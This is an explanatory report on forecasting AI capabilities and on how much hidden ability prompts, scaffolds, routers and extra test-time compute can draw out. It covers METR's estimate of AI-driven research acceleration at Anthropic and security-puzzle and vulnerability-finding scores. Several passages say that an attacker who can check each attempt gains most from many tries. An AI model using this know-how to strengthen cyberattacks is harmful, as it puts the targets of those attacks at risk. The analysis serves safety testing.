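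In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) asked whether models that score no better than guessing can be used to predict when a later model will do better. Fine-tuning on a task makes scores start to rise in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data makes them start to rise in weaker models still. The team fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of data, recorded the pre-training loss at which scores began to rise for each amount, and fitted a curve to those points. They then extended the curve towards no fine-tuning data to predict the loss at which scores would begin to rise with ordinary prompting.

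They tested the method on four benchmarks where larger public models had already shown the rise, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems. In the best cases, it correctly predicted whether scores would have begun to rise in models trained with up to four times as much computation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation used for leading models was growing four to five times a year, so a fourfold lead gives at most about a year's warning. The forecaster also has to know which task to fine-tune on, so the method cannot predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

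*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how often this kind of prediction works by reanalysing 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study, whose largest model had 6.9 billion parameters. Only 18 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably, as scaling laws assume. On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, or was too noisy or showed too little trend to fit. Changing the text used to measure loss, or details of the task setup, could make a predictable task unpredictable.

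The earlier study had reported success in predicting an average over 17 tasks, chosen because a small model already beat chance on them. The two results are compatible, since errors on separate tasks partly cancel in an average and the selection had removed many of the difficult cases. For safety, though, the ability that matters may be a single task that small models cannot do. The failures that Lourie and colleagues found also went in both directions, since a forecaster who assumed smooth improvement would have underestimated performance on the tasks that jumped and overestimated it on those that got worse.

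### Extending a trend through time

Many forecasters ignore model size and extend a line through the best results to date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several types of curve to four measures of ability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Forecasts that extended the older, slower trend on those three measures would have been too low.

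Revised measurements can also make the same forecast look too high or too low. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January 2026, the estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, though the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over a year, a 109-day doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 10, and an 89-day one by about 17. UK AISI has also revised its doubling times.

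### Forecasts that were too low

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in June 2022. He published the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The best model in 2021 scored about 7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, forecasters expected 57.1%, and the best model scored 67.5%. Steinhardt wrote that he had expected even lower scores than the forecasters did.

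The MATH record came from Minerva, a Google model with extra training on scientific and mathematical text. It scored 33.6% with one answer per question and 50.3% when Google generated many answers to each question and took the most common. The forecast was 37.6 points too low, and about 17 of those points came from taking the most common answer. Without that method, the forecast would still have missed by about 21 points, which is a large error.

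The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier questions. One question asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that it would happen by 2025, with a median date of 2035. AI specialists gave an 8.6% chance, with a median date of 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level scores in July 2025. In its 2025 review of the tournament, the institute found that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.3% to the actual outcomes on four AI benchmarks, and specialists 24.6%. Both groups had expected slower progress, but the specialists' forecasts were more accurate.

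The institute's 2026 panels have also tended to underestimate AI abilities. On the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test built from programming contests, panellists forecast a score of 14%, and a model scored 33%. They also expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but it was already 3.1 hours in May. That forecast would be about right only if progress nearly stopped for the remaining seven months.

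### Forecasts that were too high

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people within a few years. When they graded its measurable predictions, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a later grading raised the figure to about 75%. At those rates, developments that the scenario places two years ahead would take about 32 to 37 months. For example, the scenario predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, by the middle of 2025, but the best published result that summer was about 75%. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts of this kind overstate the length of tasks AI can complete in real research work by an even larger margin.

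Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from the public, have also pushed dates back. After GPT-4 came out in 2023, their median date for "weakly general AI" was around 2026. By July 2026 it had moved to August 2028. The question requires a single system to pass a form of Turing test, do well on a language test and on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from limited play. Developers have had little reason to build one system that does all of this, so the delay may be due more to the question's conditions than to the pace of AI progress. But the forecasters had read those conditions when they gave the earlier date. Before 2022 the median had been far later, so Metaculus forecasters have at different times been too slow and too quick to change their estimates.

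Experts misjudged the practical benefit of AI tools by an even wider margin. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI allowed on only some of the tasks. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time needed by 39%, machine learning experts by 38%, and the programmers themselves by 24%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). In a later trial, returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speed-up may be much higher, because the programmers and tasks most likely to benefit tended to drop out. The original forecasts, made for 2025, may therefore be closer to the truth for 2026.

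### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

People also forecast how fast AI abilities will improve, and the most important recent evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. In a passage that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

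The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals'.

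The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at about 1.4, but by different reasoning. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which could have produced a one-time jump that makes the whole line look steeper. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their more capable successors.) Defenders of the estimate reply that METR relied mostly on other evidence. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster.

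The estimate also depends on models that outsiders could not test. Infobae reports that Anthropic published a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR said its own figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. A forecaster with only public data would have had a weaker case for acceleration, however good their method.

Most forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up. Zvi reports that METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt has since said he was seriously wrong. Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. *AI 2027* predicted a speed-up of this size in early 2027,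 which was a few months too late if METR is right, though it predicted faster progress on benchmarks than has occurred.

A simple calculation helps explain why the result surprised people. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats overall progress as growth in training computation plus improvement in algorithms. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, so the extra speed must come from algorithms. If algorithms supplied half of the old rate of progress, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total (½ + 3 × ½ = 2). Researchers also need computation for experiments, and Cotra assumes that this matters as much as their labour. For algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, researchers' effective labour would then have to rise by the square of that speed-up, or about four to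 nine times.

The same model can also be used to estimate overall progress from researchers' productivity. *My picture of the present in AI*, from earlier in 2026, estimated that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic was about 1.6 times as fast. Even if all research work had sped up that much, algorithms would improve only 1.26 times as fast (the square root of 1.6), and overall progress would be about 1.13 times as fast if algorithms supplied half of it. That is close to the bottom of Greenblatt's range, so his forecast was reasonable given what people believed about productivity. Either researchers' productivity had risen far more than those estimates, or the model is wrong, or much of the acceleration has other causes. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty.

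Direct evidence on productivity is poor. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR considers the polls very weak evidence. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic merged per day that its researchers had become more than twice as productive. Not all of his colleagues agreed, and the inference depends on the new code being as useful per line as the old.

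This counts as an underestimate by the forecasters, but its size is unclear. METR would not find 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range, surprising. That figure is too low by 0.1 if Ord's 1.4 is correct, and by much more if METR's central estimate is correct.

Anthropic's own assessment was also close to the level at which it had promised stronger precautions, a twofold speedup in progress. In its August risk report, the company said the speedup was below that level. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The estimate is so uncertain that a figure just under two gives little assurance that the true speedup is less than twofold.

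### A steady bias or a selection of misses

It is easy to find predictions that badly underestimated or overestimated AI. The Olympiad forecast underestimated it, but the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton overestimated it in 2016 when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Commentators repeat both predictions because they were so wrong, so neither helps much in estimating how often forecasters are wrong or by how much.

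Steinhardt's four questions are more useful because he published them in advance and reported all the results. Progress exceeded the median forecast on three questions and fell short on the fourth, which tested whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately altered images. If the forecasts were unbiased and the questions independent, at least three of four results would exceed the median 31% of the time, so the direction of the errors is weak evidence that the forecasters were too pessimistic. The size of the errors is stronger evidence that they were both pessimistic and overconfident, because two results fell outside their 90% intervals, which would happen by chance only about 5% of the time.

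The questions were not independent. A better general-purpose model raises scores in mathematics, science and programming together, so ten benchmark forecasts for the same year may amount to only two or three separate tests of a forecaster. MATH and MMLU also appear in both Steinhardt's set and the 2022 tournament, and some of the same models surprised both groups of forecasters.

Timing can also bias the record. In a hypothetical case, forecasters in 2022 predict that twenty achievements will each arrive in 2035. By 2026, three have happened, so the forecasts for those three were too late. Several of the others may not arrive until 2050, but nobody can count those errors before 2035. When forecasters give distant dates, the early record will therefore contain mostly underestimates of AI, even if the forecasts are unbiased overall. When forecasters predict rapid change, the early record can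 contain mostly overestimates, because their deadlines pass first.

How well forecasts match results also depends on the question. Benchmark forecasts usually concern the highest score that any developer achieves, and developers work hard to raise scores on well-known benchmarks, so forecasters have to predict that effort as well as the models' abilities. Questions about practical usefulness don't involve a similar effort to raise scores, and the programmers' trial suggests that experts can be far too optimistic about how useful AI will be.

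A fairer sample would begin with a large set of questions chosen by a fixed rule, before anyone knows which will prove interesting. It would cover reliability, failures and working time saved, as well as benchmark records. Each question would state the tools and token budget allowed, so that gains from a better scaffold would not be mistaken for gains from a better model. Graders would score the full range of each forecast, treat closely related questions as one group, and keep scoring until every deadline had passed. They would also compare the forecasters with a simple rule, such as extending the trend of the previous two years, since even an inaccurate forecast is useful if it errs by less than the rule does.

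No existing collection meets all these conditions. Among the forecasts with published medians, those about benchmark scores have been too low more often than too high since 2021, and the largest errors were in mathematics and programming. That would justify raising a cautious benchmark prediction and widening its range. The record gives no similar reason to raise forecasts of what AI will achieve in ordinary work. In the programmers' trial, the experts were wrong even about whether the tools would help.

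## Gains found after training through prompts, tools and fine-tuning

A model's scores can keep rising after training as people find better ways to use it. The most informative comparisons test the same model twice and change only the method. However, if the gain comes from a calculator or further training, part of the ability may come from that addition rather than the original model.

### Prompts that ask for reasoning

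Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues gave models prompts containing a few solved problems, either with only the answers or with the working as well. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored 17.9% with the answer-only prompt and 56.9% with the prompt that included the working.

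A model does about the same amount of computation for every token, so it can do very little if it answers a five-step problem immediately. Writing out the steps first allows more computation and puts intermediate results where the model can read them. "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" tested whether extra length alone explained the gain by having the model write a row of dots before its answer. It also tested putting the reasoning after the answer. Both variants scored about the same as the ordinary prompt, so the gain depended on the content of the steps and on their coming before the answer.

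The benefit depended heavily on model size. The same change of prompt raised the score of PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version from 9.6% to 29.9%, but the 8-billion version's score fell slightly, from 4.9% to 4.1%. Anyone who had tried the method only on the smallest model would have concluded that it did not help.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got similar gains without any solved examples by adding "Let's think step by step" after the question. This raised the score of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Dropping "step by step" from the prompt cut the MultiArith score to 57.5%, and replacing the prompt with an irrelevant remark about a restaurant gave 17.5%. A tester could not have inferred from the original 17.7% that 78.7% was possible.

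### Scaffolds and tools

SWE-bench tests whether models can fix faults in real software. In the simplest setup, a search program picks out files that look relevant, and the model reads them and writes a fix in a single response. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 1.31% of the 2,294 faults this way. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built *SWE-agent*, a scaffold that lets a model search files, edit them and run the program over many turns. With it, the same model fixed 12.47%. Some of the benchmark's tests are faulty, but both setups used the same tests.

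On a smaller version of the benchmark with 300 faults, GPT-4 Turbo scored 2.67% in the simple setup, 11% with a plain command line and 18% in SWE-agent. Slightly more than half of the gain therefore came from letting the model act and see the results, without commands designed specially for it. OpenAI reported in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) that GPT-4's score on this smaller version ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the scaffold.

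Security researchers at Google found an even larger difference in *Project Naptime* (2024), where GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 71%, and then to 100% with repeated attempts. Meta's original test gave the model little opportunity to investigate. Google's scaffold let it work much as a human researcher would, by reading code, running programs and having its answers checked automatically. On a harder group of memory-bug tests, the top score rose from 24% to 76%.

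*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Palisade Research, 2024) is a weaker comparison, though people often cite it as the same kind of evidence. Palisade tested agents on InterCode-CTF, a set of security puzzles at about secondary-school level. The agents alternated between planning and acting, and could try each puzzle several times. They solved 95% of the puzzles, compared with 29% and 72% in earlier published results. But the 29% came from a Google DeepMind team testing older Gemini models, while Palisade used OpenAI models, so the 66-point difference reflects both better models and better methods. The result shows that published benchmark scores can be far below what a small team can reach with ordinary tools, but not how much of that difference better methods could have closed with the older models.

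Scaffolds usually also let a model use far more text per task, so part of any such gain comes from a larger token budget.

### Converting gains into training compute

A gain of 39 points on school mathematics and one of 11 points on software faults are hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. The calculation has four steps, shown here with the PaLM scores on GSM8K:

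1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement. PaLM 62B scores 9.6%.
2. Measure the same model with the enhancement. With chain-of-thought prompting, it scores 29.9%.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that an unenhanced model would need to reach the same score. PaLM 540B scores only 17.9% without the enhancement, so C′ must be more than the compute Google used for PaLM 540B.
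4. Divide C′ by C. Google trained both models on 780 billion tokens, so their compute is proportional to their number of parameters, and 540 ÷ 62 is about 9.

The compute-equivalent gain on this test is therefore more than 9. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, an increase of 8.3 points for a factor of 8.7 means that 20.3 points would need a factor of about 200. But this estimate is based on only two models, and nobody knows whether the line continues beyond them. Davidson and colleagues fitted such a line for Minerva, the mathematics model that surprised forecasters in 2022, and got a gain of 1.2 million on one benchmark. They thought some estimates made this way were implausibly high, and for most methods they report only a lower bound.

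They sorted the methods into five categories. Each row of the table gives one example, with the compute used for fine-tuning as a share of the original training compute and the compute used to run the model as a multiple of the usual amount.

| Category | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and calendar | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | 1× |
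| Prompting | Chain of thought | About 9 on GSM8K | None | Up to 10× |
| Scaffolding | An agent that explores several lines of attack on a programming problem | Over 10 | None | About 80× |
| Choosing among solutions | A second model rates 100 answers and submits the best | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200× |
| Better data for fine-tuning | A model writes programming puzzles and trains on the solutions that work | Over 22 | 0.04% | 1× |

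Most of the surveyed methods improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%, though Minerva's cost about 10%. The running costs matter less to someone who needs a single success than to a company serving millions of users.

### Why the estimates are probably too high

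Davidson and colleagues took their figures from published papers, usually one for each method, and ran no experiments of their own. Researchers mostly publish methods that work, and they choose which benchmarks to report. The survey's calculation also requires results from a larger model without the enhancement, which researchers are more likely to include when the comparison favours their method. Where a paper allowed several comparisons on one benchmark, the survey normally used the one with the highest gain.

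The survey includes a paper on AlphaCode, a system for programming contests. DeepMind added six techniques in turn to a model with a billion parameters, and the share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Three of the six steps lowered the score slightly, and two of the others supplied most of the improvement. A survey of papers about single successful techniques would have missed the three that lowered the score.

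A large compute-equivalent gain can also mean that extra training compute does little for a particular test. If a model ten times larger scores barely higher, any method that helps at all will appear equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in compute. This probably affected the PaLM estimate, because Google had trained the 540-billion-parameter version on too little text for its size. A better-trained model would have scored higher without chain of thought, making the calculated gain smaller.

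In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues re-estimated the gain from chain of thought using newer models of 52 and 175 billion parameters. The gain was a factor of between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. On the eighth, a set of algebra questions, the calculation gave a meaningless 0.05 because the larger model did worse than the smaller one without chain of thought. The seven benchmarks involved less mathematics than the original ones, which partly explains why the gains were smaller than first estimated. A single number for chain of thought would be misleading, since the gain was a factor of nine on one test and at most two on most others.

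The gains also cannot simply be multiplied together, because two methods worth a factor of ten each may correct the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns from combining methods. They also could not calculate a gain for many agents, because a model without tools cannot do the task at any size. Their survey is good evidence that cheap methods can produce large improvements in particular areas, but a developer cannot use it to work out how far to adjust its next model's score upward.

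### How much the developer has already gained

*Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements* (2024) reports the METR experiments on GPT-4 that doubters cite. OpenAI's fine-tuning raised the model's score from 5% to 30%, a gain METR compared in size to the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own work on prompts, tools and scaffolds added another 8 points.

Treating METR's 195 tasks as independent and the two scores as separate samples gives a 95% interval of about −1 to 17 points for the 8-point difference. Running both agents on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, but similarities among the tasks make it less precise. The data therefore do not rule out a gain large enough to raise the 30% score by more than half.

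METR's results help interpret the survey by Davidson and colleagues, which counts developers' own fine-tuning among its enhancements. One of the survey's highest figures, a gain of more than 3,900, is for OpenAI's training of GPT-3 to follow instructions, measured by how often people preferred the answers. Developers now do this kind of training before release. It matters to a forecaster who looks only at pre-training, but it cannot cause a surprise after release if the developer tests the finished model. The gains that matter then are those that other people can still add, which made up about a quarter of the total in METR's experiment.

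One experiment from early 2024 cannot establish that fraction for other models. METR had limited time and used a particular set of tasks, and Google's work on GPT-4 Turbo a few months later found a far larger gain in a specialised field. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had already fine-tuned GPT-4 to be a good general assistant, while the published security test had run the model under very poor conditions.

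### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Scaffolds still make a large difference to the strongest models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold that the foundation uses for every developer's models, and 99.9% in a scaffold that uses features OpenAI designed for managing context. Managing context means deciding which parts of a long record stay in the text the model reads at each step.

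One reading is that Astra could play the games all along, but the standard scaffold limited its performance. The weights were the same, and nobody gave the model the answers. If the allowed methods include OpenAI's features, the elicitation gap was at least 37.2 points, and anyone who had only the standard result would have badly underestimated the most Astra could achieve.

The other reading is that the second score belongs to a larger system that includes Astra. Playing such a game well involves keeping track of earlier moves and discarding useless ones, and OpenAI's software did some of this. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (The Next Web, 2026) took this view. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, since they might also gain from software their own developers designed.

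Both readings fit the two numbers, and which one to use depends on what the score is for. Comparing models requires the common scaffold. An assessment of what Astra's users can do should include any software OpenAI gives them, so 99.9% is the more relevant figure if they have those features. Neither score shows how much the features would help on other work. Testing the features on long tasks that OpenAI did not design them for would give some idea, as would giving rival models equally well-fitted scaffolds.

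### Prompting newer models

Small changes in wording now seem to matter less than scaffolds, although there is less evidence for this than common advice suggests. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) compared three prompts on GSM8K. One contained only the question, one added a request to think step by step, and one added strict rules, such as using only the numbers in the problem and no common sense. On 100 problems, GPT-4o scored 88%, 93% and 97% respectively. On 1,317 problems, GPT-5 scored 96.36% with the step-by-step request and 94.00% with the strict rules.

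The strict rules prevented some errors in GPT-4o. In one problem, a host needed 0.75 gift bags for each invited guest because a quarter of guests would not come. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o subtracted the missing guests twice. The strict rules made it take the wording literally and get the right answer. Khan attributes GPT-5's losses to the same rules, arguing that they made it too literal about problems it would otherwise have understood.

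The evidence of harm to GPT-5 comes from 31 problems, and the evidence of benefit to GPT-4o from only four. Khan also ran each prompt only once per problem. He labelled the GPT-5 version as a preview from October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it is unclear exactly which model he tested.

Prompting adds fewer points to newer models' scores partly because they have less room to improve on an easy test. Asking for step-by-step reasoning added 30 points to GPT-3's score on GSM8K in 2022 and 5 points to GPT-4o's in Khan's test. But without that request, GPT-3 got about 90% of the problems wrong and GPT-4o only 12%. The request therefore removed about a third of GPT-3's errors and two fifths of GPT-4o's, so this comparison does not show that newer models respond less to good prompts.

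Standard prompts can still hide ability on a minority of questions. Hakim tested 31 openly available models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026). On 115 of the problems, or 7.7%, small models did better than large ones, by 28 points on average. Hakim suspected that the large models were missing correct answers because their responses were too long. He retested seven models on those problems, limiting responses to 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension. The larger models gained 26.3 points and the small ones lost 3.1.

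This does not prove, as Hakim says it does, that the large models had superior hidden abilities. He chose the problems because large models failed them, and a model that fails by a narrow margin may succeed after almost any change of prompt. Testing a neutral rewording of the same questions would have shown how much of the gain came from brevity. The effect also varied by subject. The large models overtook the small ones on two benchmarks, but the gap did not shrink on reading comprehension.

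Even if the whole effect is real, a gain of 26.3 points on 7.7% of problems adds only about 2 points to the overall score, and that assumes brief answers don't lower scores on the other problems. They probably would to some extent, because chain of thought works by making answers longer. Testers should try several prompts on the questions a model fails, then check the best prompt on questions that weren't used to choose it.

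### The claim that benchmarks miss 82% of performance

*The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a much larger estimate of hidden ability, claiming in its subtitle that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. Most of the team work at Martian, which develops software for choosing among AI models. They ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks, ten times per question, and compared the best single model on each benchmark with several ways of combining all 21.

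| Method | Average score | Average reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one answer | 82.4% | None |
| For each question, the model with the best chance of success, one answer | 88.8% | 54% |
| One answer from every model, keeping any that is correct | 91.7% | 66% |
| Ten answers from every model, keeping any that is correct | 95.2% | 82% |

The 82% is a reduction in errors. The average score rises by 12.8 points, from 82.4% to 95.2%, so the best single model already achieves most of the performance that the subtitle seems to say is missing. The averaging method also makes the reduction look larger. Fowler and colleagues calculate the reduction in errors for each benchmark and then average the results, so going from 97.4% to 100% on an easy programming test counts as a 100% reduction. Comparing the average error rates instead, 17.6% and 4.8%, gives a reduction of 73%. By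 the same calculation, the 54% becomes 36%.

The methods also require different information. Suppose three models have a 50%, 30% and 10% chance of answering a question correctly. Choosing the best one in advance gives a 50% chance. Asking all three and keeping any correct answer gives 68.5%, and asking each of them ten times gives more than 99.99%. The last two figures can only be achieved if someone can recognise the correct answer. Fowler and colleagues state that their calculation assumes a judge that never makes a mistake and costs nothing.

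A perfect judge, which picks the correct answer whenever at least one model gives it, can score highly on a multiple-choice test even if the models are weak. GPQA Diamond, one of the 16 benchmarks, has four options per question. If 21 people each guessed at random, at least one would be right 99.8% of the time, and that would be the judge's score. The real models scored 100% under this rule. The best of them had scored 94% alone, so they were clearly not guessing, but the last six points are not evidence of hidden knowledge.

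The 54% figure avoids this problem because it allows only one answer per question. Fowler and colleagues also corrected it for luck. With ten answers from each model, the model that seems best on a question may just have been lucky, and always picking it inflates the result. On one programming benchmark, the correction lowered the estimate from 53.6% to 49.1%. The corrected figure is a fair estimate of how well someone could do if they already knew each model's chance of success on every question, which no user does.

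These figures compare one model with a collection of 21, so they include the abilities of 20 other models and don't measure the elicitation gap for a single model. A safety tester can learn little from them about what a new model can do, but they might be more useful to someone studying what attackers could do with all the models on the market.

### How much of that gap a user could obtain

A router is a program that chooses which model should answer a question. Unlike the ideal selector in Fowler and colleagues' calculation, it can't check which models are right before choosing. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best methods still scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below a selector with access to the answers. A simple method, which finds similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them, was among the top two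 on every benchmark.

Most of the gap came from questions that only a few models could answer. On one benchmark, these were 14% of the questions but accounted for about 65% of the gap. The routers had mainly learned which models were good overall, but these questions often need a model that is usually worse. Lu and colleagues gave eight routers about ten times as many training questions, along with larger and better-trained components, and accuracy rose by only 1.24 points on average. They also checked whether lucky answers explained the gap by sampling ten answers from each model and counting a model as correct only if most of them were. About 93% of the gap remained.

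Routers make modest gains over the best single model. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested routers with 13 leading models, of which GPT-5 was the best. The best routers raised average accuracy by up to 4% relative to GPT-5, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several did no better than using GPT-5 for everything. OpenRouter, a commercial service, did 24.7% worse, but the comparison is not exact because it chose from its own list of models.

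A 4% relative gain on a score of 82.4% is about 3.3 points. That would be about half of the 6.4 points that Fowler and colleagues found for ideal selection, and about a quarter of the 12.8 points behind the 82% claim. This comparison is rough because the two teams used different models and tests. The 4% gain was also the best result, so a typical user should expect less.

Better routers could still appear. As *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) argues, the fact that some model in a collection answers correctly does not mean that a rule could pick that model in advance, but the failure of current routers does not prove that no rule could. Lu and colleagues suggest letting a router see part of each model's attempt before it decides.

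The advantage of consulting several models may also depend on which models are used. An earlier study of 11 small models found that asking all of them and keeping any correct answer scored 3.5 points higher on a mathematics test than choosing the ideal model for each question. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026) repeated the measurement with three models, including recent reasoning models, and found a far smaller difference. Chen cautions that stronger reasoning may not be the whole cause, because the number of models and the test procedure also changed.

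Users can get much more from models when they can reliably check the answers. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, agents carry out tasks at a command line and a program checks the results. The best single model in Fowler and colleagues' study completed 40.8% of the tasks, at about $2.61 per task. When every model made ten attempts, at least one of the 210 attempts succeeded on 74.2% of the tasks, at about $123 per task. A programmer with a thorough set of tests could pay for those attempts and keep one that worked, and so could an attacker who can see at once whether an intrusion has succeeded. A patient with a medical question would not be able to tell which of the 210 answers to trust.

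## Experiments that vary how much computation a model may spend

Researchers can separate the effect of extra computation from that of a better scaffold by keeping the model, prompt and tools the same and changing only the token budget or the number of attempts. UK AISI has run the largest experiments of this kind and found that testing with ordinary budgets underestimates ability considerably on some tests and hardly at all on others.

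### One long attempt or many short ones

A tester can use test-time compute serially, by letting the model work longer on one attempt, or in parallel, by having it start the same task several times from scratch. In a longer attempt, the model can reread its earlier work, find mistakes and change its approach.

If each independent attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

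*chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

If a model succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a task, five attempts all fail 77% of the time, and a tester who ran five would probably record a score of zero. Fifty attempts produce at least one success 92% of the time. Someone who can make fifty attempts and recognise a success would therefore usually manage a task that the tester thought the model could not do.

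This formula applies to a single task, not to the average score on a test. Suppose a model scores 5% on a test of 100 tasks. If it has a 5% chance on every task, fifty attempts at each would solve about 92. If it always solves the same five tasks and no others, fifty attempts would still solve only five.

Each attempt also has to be long enough to have a reasonable chance of success. Suppose a run of 10 million tokens succeeds 40% of the time and a run of 1 million succeeds 2% of the time. Ten short runs use as many tokens as the long one, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only 18%. If each short run had a 10% chance of success, that figure would rise to 65%, and ten short runs would be the better choice.

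### Twelve models on seven benchmarks

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models in the same simple scaffold, three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They added earlier UK AISI results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, for a total of twelve models and seven benchmarks.

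Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens on the five main benchmarks, and up to 100 million on the cybersecurity ones. A model can only read a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffold used context compaction, replacing earlier turns with a summary written by the model whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. The model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but a separate model ended the run if it judged that three answers in a row meant the same thing.

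On the main benchmarks, the team ran each model ten times on every task. In five runs, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the other five, it received feedback on whether the answer was correct or how many points it had earned, and the run ended once the answer was fully correct. The table shows the average gain compared with the budgets that published tests normally allow.

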